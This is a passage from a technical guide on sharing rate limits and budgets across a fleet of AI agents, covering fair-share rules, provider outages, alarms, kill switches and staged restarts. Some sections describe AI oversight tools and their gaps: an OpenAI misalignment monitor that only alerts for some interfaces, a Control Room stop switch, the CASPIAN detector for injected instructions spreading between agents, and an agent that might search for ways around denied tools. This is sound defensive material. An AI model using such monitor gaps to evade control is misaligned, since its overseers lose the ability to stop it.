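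The gateway should therefore divide the pool among owners first and then among each owner's agents, and count helpers' usage against the agent that started them. The table's last row assumes that the faulty agent is its owner's only agent. If all five background agents had the same owner and the gateway counted the helpers separately, 104 identities would share 950,000 tokens, and the four healthy background agents would get about 9,100 each instead of 30,000. The gateway can identify which agent started a helper from the access tokens described earlier, which nest the first agent's name inside the helper's.

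Weights let some agents have a larger share. Suppose every agent requests 60,000 tokens a minute. With equal weights, each of the 40 agents would get 50,000. If the 15 customer-facing agents had twice the weight of the others, they would each get their full 60,000, and the other 25 would get 44,000 each. Unlike strict priority, weights never cut an agent off completely.

### Sharing several limits at once

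A gateway may have to ration requests as well as tokens, since Anthropic limits both. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) extends max-min fairness to several resources. A user's dominant resource is the one it takes the largest share of, and the rule makes those shares equal across users.

Suppose the limits are 1,000 requests and 2,000,000 input tokens a minute, and two teams want as much as they can get. One team sends requests of 30,000 tokens, each of which uses 0.1% of the request limit and 1.5% of the token limit. The other sends requests of 300 tokens, each of which uses 0.1% of the request limit and 0.015% of the token limit. The rule gives the first team about 58 requests a minute and the second about 870, so each gets 87% of the resource it needs most. If each team had half of both limits instead, the first could send about 33 requests a minute and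 the second 500.

Ghodsi and colleagues show that, under their rule, no user would be better off with an equal split of every resource, and none can gain by lying about what its work requires. The rule doesn't protect against false identities. With a single resource it is the same as max-min fairness, so an agent could still gain by posing as 100 agents.

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has a harder problem, because the machines' capacity varies. Long requests take up more memory and slow everything down, and nobody knows how long an answer will be until the model finishes it. In *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*, Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024) solve this by keeping a counter for each client. The server picks its next request from the waiting client with the lowest counter. It then adds *w<sub>p</sub>* to that client's counter for every input token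 and *w<sub>q</sub>* for every output token as the model produces it. The output weight is normally higher, since models process input in parallel but generate output one token at a time.

When a client returns after a quiet period, the server raises that client's counter to at least the lowest counter among the waiting clients. Without this step, an agent that had been idle all night could take all of the server's capacity in the morning until its counter caught up.

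Sheng and colleagues prove that the service received by any two clients with requests constantly waiting never differs by more than

2 × max(*w<sub>p</sub>L*, *w<sub>q</sub>M*)

where *L* is the longest allowed input and *M* is the number of tokens that fit in the machine's memory for one batch. If an output token counts double, inputs are short and memory holds 10,000 tokens, the difference is at most 40,000 weighted tokens, whether the clients have been waiting for a minute or a day. By comparison, a fixed number of requests per minute holds clients back even when the machine has nothing else to do.

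*Equinox* (2025) criticises this method because equal numbers of tokens can require very different amounts of computing. It proposes two counters, one for the service users receive and one for the resources they consume. The criticism matters less to a company that buys its model from a provider, since the provider's limits and prices are mostly in tokens.

### When the quota check itself fails

Every request depends on the gateway, so a fault in the gateway can do more harm than a faulty agent. Google Cloud had a failure of this kind on 12 June 2025. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from an affected customer, reproduces Google's full incident report.

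Google uses software called Service Control to check requests to its cloud services against customers' permissions and quotas. On 29 May, Google added a feature to it for further quota checks. The new code couldn't handle missing data and had no switch for turning it on gradually. Google released the code one region at a time, but the faulty part ran only when a new kind of policy was present, so the rollout never tested it.

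According to Google (2025), an invalid automated quota update introduced a policy with blank fields at about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June. Google's database copied the policy around the world within seconds. Service Control crashed in every region, restarted, read the blank fields and crashed again.

Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and finished turning off the faulty check within 40. Most regions then recovered, but in one large region the restarting copies of Service Control, which had no randomised backoff, all read the same database at once and overloaded it. Engineers had to slow the restarts down, and full recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. The affected services included Google's Gemini models for cloud customers, so a fleet could have lost access to its model while using almost none of its quota. Ventrata had trouble with online orders and payments.

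Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had two similar failures later that year. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reports that the first lasted about two hours and ten minutes, and the second affected 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. In both cases a configuration change reached the whole network within seconds, according to sysdesign-wiki's summary of the repairs, *Code Orange* (2026).

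Separate gateways for each group of agents wouldn't prevent this if they all loaded the same bad settings at the same moment. The company should change one gateway first and wait before changing the next. Anthropic's limits are easy to misread, because the list for a workspace normally leaves out any limit inherited from the organisation. A gateway that treated a missing limit as zero would stop every agent, and one that treated it as unlimited would stop rationing.

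A gateway that stores conversations can also mix them up. In an early version of Pandey and Singh's test, 100 conversations updated one shared record at the same time. The backup model received fragments of other conversations, and the share of conversations it could continue correctly fell to about 28%. In a real fleet, a customer might have read someone else's messages.

### Letting requests through when a check is broken

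A check fails open if requests pass while it is broken, and fails closed if they don't. After its outage, Google promised to make Service Control fail open. A middle option is to keep using the last settings that worked. Cloudflare now prefers this where possible, and sysdesign-wiki calls it "fail stale."

Whether a fleet's gateway check should fail open or closed depends on whether something behind the gateway still limits the damage and whether the company could undo it. Suppose the gateway's budget check breaks for three hours during the fault. If it fails open, the rate limit still caps model spending at $6 a minute, so the fleet would spend at most $1,080, which is $432 more than usual. If it fails closed, all 40 agents stop, and the 15 customer-facing ones miss about 270 customers. Failing open is better unless an unanswered customer costs the company less than $1.60.

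The answer is different for other paid services, where an unchecked agent could cost as much as the accounting agent did.

| Broken check | What could happen if requests pass | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Model rate limit and fair shares | The provider refuses about 8% of demand | Fail open, with the last known shares if possible |
| Model budget | Up to $6 a minute | Fail open for a few hours |
| Budget for other paid services | Possibly tens of thousands of dollars an hour | Fail closed |
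| Permission to issue refunds or delete data | Losses that may be permanent | Fail closed |
| GitHub request limits | GitHub may ban the account | Continue at a low fixed rate |
| Email reminders | AWS may pause all the company's email | Fail closed |
| Email replies to customers who have just written | A few bounced messages | Fail open |
| Safety filter on answers | Harmful answers reach customers | Fail closed |

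According to Google Cloud (2026), a configuration change on 27 February 2026 disrupted a safety filter that all Gemini models share, and many requests failed for nearly two hours. Failing closed was probably right if the alternative was to send out unfiltered answers. But pay-as-you-go customers mostly received 429 errors, which usually mean that a customer has exceeded a usage limit. Their engineers could easily have spent the time looking for a runaway agent that didn't exist. A company's own gateway should return an error other than 429 when one of its checks is broken.

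None of these choices helps if the gateway holds the only model key and stops working entirely. The company could keep a second key elsewhere for the customer-facing agents to use in an emergency. That key should belong to a separate workspace with its own cap, because the gateway's limits won't apply to it. The workspace shouldn't contain customers' files, in case someone steals the key.

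## Detecting trouble in a pool and restoring service

Caps and queues give a company time to deal with a faulty agent, but a person or program still has to detect the fault and stop the agent. How quickly that has to happen depends on the pool.

### How long until a pool runs out

Suppose a pool has *R* left, the agents draw *D* a minute and the pool refills at *r* a minute. If *D* is greater than *r*, the pool will be empty after

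*R* / (*D* − *r*) minutes

In the running example, this gives nearly 12 minutes for a full token bucket (2,000,000 / 170,000) and about five days for the spare money in the budget. A suspension can't be predicted this way, because the provider can close an account that is well within its limits.

The 12 minutes depend on the size of the fault. If the agent had jumped to 2,000,000 tokens a minute, the bucket would have emptied in 1.7 minutes, and at 850,000 it would have lasted 100 minutes.

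An alarm prevents the shortage only if

reading interval + reporting delay + time to confirm + time to act < time to exhaustion

Suppose a monitor checks usage every minute, the provider's figures arrive five minutes late, and the monitor waits for two more readings to rule out a brief burst. By then eight minutes have passed, and an engineer would have less than four minutes to open a laptop, find the agent and stop it. Reading the response headers at the gateway removes the five-minute delay, but software should still take the first action. The usage charts in Anthropic's console are much too coarse for this kind of monitoring, because they show only the highest per-minute usage in each hour.

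| Pool | Time to exhaustion | Quickest signal | Who should act first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model rate limit | 12 minutes | Headers on each response | Software |
| Ramp limit | None; refusals start at once | Error code | Software |
| GitHub requests | 8 minutes, if one agent makes ten a second | Headers on each response | Software |
| Email reputation | 3 minutes, at one bad reminder a second | The company's own count of bounces | Software |
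| Spare budget | 5 days | Usage per key, minutes old | A person |
| Account standing | No warning | A failed test request | A person, with a backup ready |

The email figure uses the earlier example, in which 15 of the day's 1,500 messages had bounced and 80% of the reminders would bounce. The account reaches a 10% bounce rate after sending 193 reminders.

The five days before the budget runs out may include a weekend. If the fault began at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody looked until 9 a.m. on Monday, the agent would have spent $11,340, just over half of the spare money. An agent can spend much faster on other paid services, as the accounting agent did when it spent $50,000 in an hour.

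Alarms should be based on the time left rather than the percentage left. An alarm set at 10% of the token bucket would go off about 70 seconds before the first refusal, while one set at ten minutes left would go off less than two minutes into the fault. Percentage alerts on budgets also come late. If the fault began on the 1st, an alert at 85% of the $60,000 would arrive early on the 10th, about a day and a half before all 40 agents stopped. Comparing spending with the normal rate would reveal the fault after one day, when the fleet had spent about $6,000 instead of $1,728.

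### Signals worth collecting

| Signal | Healthy fleet | During the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens a minute for each agent | 30,000 | 1,000,000 for one agent |
| Tokens a minute for each owner | 150,000 for the owner of the five background agents | 1,120,000 |
| Time left in the pool | Unlimited | 12 minutes, and falling |
| Share of requests refused | Near zero | Near zero for 12 minutes, then about 8% |
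| Attempts per original request | 1.0 | About 1.08, once refusals start |
| Agents whose errors are rising | None or one | Up to 40 at once |

The totals for each owner catch an agent that splits its work among helpers, since each helper may look quieter than a normal agent.

OpenAI offers an alert for sustained use near a rate limit, and the alert counts use across all the models that share the limit. It is worth switching on, but the company running the agents still needs its own count of each agent's use to find the cause.

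Operators can tell from the average number of attempts per request whether the fleet could recover without help. If each attempt uses capacity and the average is above 1.67 (the limit divided by normal demand), retries alone can keep the pool overloaded after the faulty agent has stopped.

Errors that rise together in unrelated agents are the clearest sign of a shared pool. Suppose each of the 40 agents independently has a 1% chance of a burst of errors in any five-minute period. Five or more agents would then have bursts in the same period about once in 20,000 periods, or once every ten months of working hours. If this happens more often, the agents almost certainly share a cause.

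The inventory then helps operators narrow down which pool is in trouble. If only the 20 coding agents fail, the GitHub account is the likely cause. If the background agents fail too but the customer-facing ones don't, the cause is probably web search. If all 40 fail, operators have to use the error codes to tell whether the cause is the model's rate limit, its key, the budget or the payment card.

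Correlated errors can also reveal links that a provider's engineers had overlooked. On 9 July 2025, one of OpenAI's models and ChatGPT's search feature failed during the same hour. According to OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search*, a faulty code change had reached a cluster that mainly managed low-priority work but also ran part of both services.

Regular test requests are the easiest way to detect a suspension or a provider's outage. Salesforce's *Detecting OpenAI AI Provider Issues in Under 10 Minutes* describes a system that sends queries to AI models to find failures before the providers report them. Ten minutes is nearly as long as the token bucket would last, so a fleet should send a test every minute. If a test to the main provider fails while one to the backup provider succeeds, the company's own network is probably working.

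Changes to monitoring need as much care as any other change to the system. In December 2024, OpenAI's rollout of new telemetry software, which collects monitoring data, disrupted all of its services for more than four hours.

### Alarms that combine several signals

AWS recommends a composite alarm for fleets of agents. It combines the number of requests in progress, the rate of token use and the length of the queue into a contention score. When the score passes a threshold, software denies tools to low-priority agents or turns off features customers can do without. AWS doesn't specify the weights or the threshold.

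A combined score should cause fewer false alarms than any one signal, but it can react later. If the faulty agent makes one very large request at a time, the number of requests in progress hardly changes, and no queue forms until the bucket is empty. For the first 12 minutes only the token rate is abnormal, so an alarm that needed two of the three signals would not go off until refusals began. Denying the agent tools might not stop it, because it could spend more tokens looking for a way around the refusal. Blocking its access to the model is more direct, and AWS's policy controls can do that too.

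*SPOQ* (Carbowitz and Kumar, 2026) describes a system for coordinating coding agents that also uses graded thresholds. A plan must average 95 out of 100 on ten measures, with no score below 90, before agents carry it out. Finished code must also average 95, with no score below 80. These thresholds measure the quality of the work, so an agent could pass them all while exhausting the rate limit.

Two other SPOQ rules do protect shared resources. After one agent got stuck in a retry loop while installing software, the developers limited retries to three and added a check before installation. They also capped simultaneous requests at the number the model server could handle. On a server with two slots, the capped version ran steadily at about 1.4 times the speed of doing one task at a time. Without the cap, the speed varied between nearly that of two slots and nearly that of one.

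The 40 agents could have graded thresholds for the pool itself:

| Trigger | Action |
|---|---|
| An agent uses 90,000 tokens a minute for three minutes | Alert its owner |
| Less than ten minutes left in two readings, 30 seconds apart | Hold the heaviest agent to 120,000 tokens a minute and alert the engineer on call |
| Less than five minutes left | Pause the background agents |
| Less than two minutes left | Pause the coding agents |

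In the running example, the gateway would restrict the faulty agent less than three minutes after the fault began. The bucket would then refill, and no other agent would have to stop. The later steps are for faults that no single agent causes. If a bad prompt tripled every agent's use, the bucket would empty in 75 seconds, and the gateway would almost immediately have to pause the 25 agents that are not customer-facing. The 15 customer-facing agents would then need 1,350,000 tokens a minute, which is within the limit.

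### Alerts and hard stops

An alert tells a person about a problem, while a hard stop blocks further requests without waiting for anyone. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, which describes a service that watches for harmful behaviour by models, warns that setting up an alert doesn't turn on automatic stopping.

In that service, the result also depends on how the agent calls the model. OpenAI's system can block a conversation if the requests preserve its context in certain ways. For other requests through the same interface, it can only send alerts, and it doesn't monitor requests through the older Chat Completions interface at all. A fleet that used all three methods would have three levels of protection from the same system, so the company should test each stop on an agent using each method.

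Alerts are enough when a person can act well before the pool runs out, as in the first few days of a budget fault. Pools that empty in minutes need a hard stop, preferably on one agent. A hard stop on the whole pool, such as an organisation's spend limit, prevents further cost but also causes the outage the company was trying to avoid.

### What a monitor of agents' influence would miss

Some monitors already watch a whole group of agents for failures that spread. *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) presents one for attacks in which a malicious instruction reaches one agent and then influences others. The monitor tracks four channels between agents: messages, shared memory, tools and execution (data such as token use, delays and errors).

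For each pair of agents and each channel, CASPIAN estimates how much the first agent's activity helps to predict the second's, beyond what the second agent's own history would predict. It puts the results in a matrix and calculates the two largest singular values, *λ*<sub>1</sub> and *λ*<sub>2</sub>, which measure the strongest and second-strongest patterns of influence. A possible cascade begins when *λ*<sub>1</sub> and the sum of the two both rise while the gap

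*g* = 1 − *λ*<sub>2</sub>/*λ*<sub>1</sub>

shrinks. CASPIAN then confirms it at once from other evidence, such as influence spreading across several channels, or waits about 1/*g* turns to see whether the pattern lasts. With a gap of 0.25, it would wait four turns.

Venkatesh and colleagues tested CASPIAN on 2,908 recorded runs, covering 727 scenarios in four multi-agent frameworks. On one of these, AutoGen, it caught 86.8% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and it raised the alarm within five turns in 79.2% of cases. The best rival detector that also worked during the run caught 64.5%, and 52.1% within five turns. An AI model that judged each complete run afterwards caught 71.3%, but too late to stop an attack. CASPIAN added less than 1% to the running time. Its false alarms would still be a burden in a busy fleet, since a 5% rate would produce 50 a day from 1,000 harmless daily tasks.

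CASPIAN would not detect the fault in the running example. None of its signals measures remaining quota, and it ignores events between two agents that cannot directly influence each other. None of the 40 agents can directly influence another, so every entry in the matrix would be zero. Thirty of the test scenarios are labeled "DDOS", which usually means an attack that overloads a service, but they too start with an instruction injected into a group of connected agents.

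Its execution channel does collect some of the right data, because an exhausted rate limit looks from outside like a rise in one agent's token use followed by errors in 39 others. A similar method might find these links if each pool were added to the graph as a node. Venkatesh and colleagues didn't test that, and counting each agent's tokens would reveal this particular fault sooner.

### Stopping the fault and shedding load

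The response should start by finding the faulty agent. If the gateway counts tokens for each agent, this takes seconds. If all 40 agents share one key and there is no such count, the company can pause half of them, see whether the drain stops, and keep halving the suspect group until one agent is left, which takes at most six rounds. Pausing the five background agents first would disturb customers least, and in this case it would identify the right group in one round.

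A central switch makes the stop much faster. OpenAI has one for its research systems, listed among the safeguards in its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The system tracks every research job that uses a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop the job, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. It refuses the job's next request to the model, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report. The delay comes from a cache of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to remove it.

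In 35 seconds, the faulty background agent would read about 583,000 tokens, costing $1.75. The accounting agent would have spent about $490 instead of $50,000.

Control Room fails closed, which suits research on potentially dangerous models, but a company with customers waiting might prefer to keep the last known permissions for a while. Cutting off the model doesn't end a script that the agent has already started, so the company also has to stop the agent's running programs and disable its access tokens.

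Next, the company should pause low-priority work if the pool is still short. It often won't be, because without the faulty agent the token bucket gains 830,000 tokens a minute and is full again in under two and a half minutes. Pausing work is necessary if nobody has found the cause or if a backlog has built up. The company should first pause work that nobody is waiting for. During an outage in October 2025, AWS held back asynchronous jobs on its Lambda service to leave the remaining capacity for programs with someone waiting for an answer.

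Next, the gateway should stop resending requests, discard any that have waited longer than the agents' 60-second timeout, and reject new attempts with an error that agents don't retry. The company also needs to switch off any program that restarts silent agents. OpenAI advises customers to limit the number of attempts and the total time spent retrying, and never to retry quota or billing errors, which need someone to take action.

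Replacing credentials is the fourth step, and only some incidents need it. If a credential leaked, or the faulty agent found one it shouldn't have had, this step comes first, because misuse of the credential can do more harm than a shortage. If the cause was a loop, replacing keys would add risk for no benefit, but the company should still check whether any credential expired while the agents were stopped.

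### Restarting without a second failure

Clearing the first fault can overload something else, as happened in AWS's outage of 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that an error in automated address records made DynamoDB, a database service, unreachable at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers had restored the records by 2:25 a.m., but full recovery of EC2, which rents out virtual machines, took more than 11 hours longer.

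EC2 has a manager program that keeps a lease, a short-term claim, on each physical server and renews it every few minutes. The renewals depended on DynamoDB, so leases expired during the outage. When the database came back, the manager tried to renew the leases across all the servers, but there were so many that the work timed out before it finished. Each failed attempt went back into the queue, resulting in what AWS calls "congestive collapse".

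The engineers had no established procedure for this. After trying several fixes, they began at 4:14 a.m. to limit incoming work and restart selected machines, which emptied the queues. The manager had recovered all its leases by 5:28.

The backlog then moved to the program that set up network connections for new virtual machines, so the machines started before their connections were ready. Health checks on AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across machines, failed because of the missing connections, and automatic controls removed working equipment from service. Engineers turned those controls off at 9:36. They began to relax the limits on EC2 requests at 11:23 and finished at 1:50 p.m.

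Forty agents asking for new access tokens wouldn't overwhelm anything on that scale. But the order of events is comparable, because stopped agents also come back with expired credentials, old queues and lost work. A company should therefore limit incoming work before it reopens a pool, empty the old queue, watch the next pool the agents use, such as GitHub or the gateway, and remove the limits last.

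Some of AWS's recovery tools also depended on the failed database, and customers couldn't open support cases for nearly three hours. A company that plans to use an AI agent to investigate incidents should give it a model account outside the pools it will investigate.

Expired credentials caused the longest delay. Some clusters in Redshift, AWS's data-warehouse service, couldn't renew their credentials, so automation tried to replace the underlying machines. It couldn't do so while EC2 was failing. AWS finished restoring those clusters at 4:05 a.m. the next day, more than 25 hours after the database had recovered.

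Old instructions can be as harmful as old requests. In another incident, a circuit breaker had paused some of the scheduling that assigns computers to OpenAI's models, but automated systems kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When scheduling resumed, all the changes ran at once and took many of the model servers out of service, which disrupted several models for about 30 minutes. Agents should check that a task still needs doing before they resume it after a pause.

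Even with empty queues, the fleet may be unable to return all at once, because of the ramp limit on how fast its use may grow. Suppose the starting amount is 200,000 tokens a minute and the step is 100,000. If the fleet uses its full allowance every minute, the time to reach its normal demand is

(1,200,000 − 200,000) / 100,000 = 10 minutes

If all 40 agents restarted together, the provider would refuse 83% of demand in the first minute and 58% three minutes later. Customers would be affected as much as anyone. Over ten minutes, the provider would refuse requests for 5.5 million tokens, even if no agent retried. A staged restart avoids these refusals. Each agent needs 30,000 tokens a minute, so the company can start six and then add three a minute.

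| Minutes after the restart begins | Agents running | Tokens a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 customer-facing | 180,000 |
| 3 | All 15 customer-facing | 450,000 |
| 10 | All 15 customer-facing, all 20 coding, 1 background | 1,080,000 |
| 12 | All 40 | 1,200,000 |

This takes 12 minutes instead of ten because three agents use only 90,000 tokens of each 100,000-token step, but all the customer-facing agents are back after three minutes. The new agents should start at different times within each minute, since Anthropic may also treat a burst of a few seconds as a sharp increase.

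The ramp limit falls only after a period of lower use, and Anthropic's guide doesn't give its length. After a very short stop, the fleet might be able to return at full speed. A fleet that normally reads most of its input from the cache could take longer than 12 minutes to return to full speed, because its first requests count in full if the cached text has expired. With 80% of input normally cached, that is five times the usual amount. Background work that can wait could restart through Anthropic's Message Batches API, which has no ramp limit.

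The delay would be shorter at OpenAI for a fleet of this size. OpenAI advises growing by no more than 50% every 15 minutes, but only once traffic reaches 1,000,000 input tokens a minute, and the last step from there to 1,200,000 is an increase of 20%. A fleet that needed 10,000,000 would take well over an hour.

### A drill with one runaway agent

After its outage, AWS decided to build tests of how EC2's manager program recovers, as well as how it runs normally. A company can do the same for its agents by making one misbehave on purpose.

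The test agent needs its own identity and its own workspace with a spend limit of $50. It replaces one background agent and repeatedly sends harmless, uncached text. It starts at 30,000 tokens a minute and adds 90,000 each minute, which keeps it below the assumed ramp step, and reaches 1,000,000 tokens a minute after 11 minutes. A separate program stops it if the token bucket falls to 1,000,000, about five minutes later, so the drill should end before any other agent has a request refused. Each run costs at most about $30 in tokens.

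The company should run the drill three times, at a quiet hour and with engineers watching. In the first run, the agent's cap stays on. In the second, the cap is off, so the alarm on the pool has to work. In the third, the automatic actions are off too, and the on-call engineer has to find and stop the agent without knowing in advance which one it is.

| Part of the drill | What counts as a pass |
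|---|---|
| Cap on | The test agent averages no more than 120,000 tokens a minute, and its owner gets an alert within five minutes |
| Cap off, pool alarm on | The gateway restricts the right agent within three minutes of its reaching full speed |
| Automatic actions off | The engineer on call stops the agent before the safety program does, using the written procedure and their own permissions |
| All three runs | The drill causes no refusals for the other 39 agents, and attempts per request stay below 1.1 |
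| Restart afterwards | The company pauses the background agents and brings them back in stages, without ramp-limit errors, within 15 minutes |

Passing the drill counts only for a fault of this size at that hour's load. In the database experiment by Huang and colleagues, one more second of disruption led to lasting failure instead of recovery, so the company should also test larger faults on a separate copy of the system. It should repeat the drill whenever it changes a limit, a gateway or a retry rule.

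If another agent slows down or stops during any run, the drill has failed, even if every alarm worked. The company should then find out what that agent shares with the test agent and add it to the inventory before repeating the drill.
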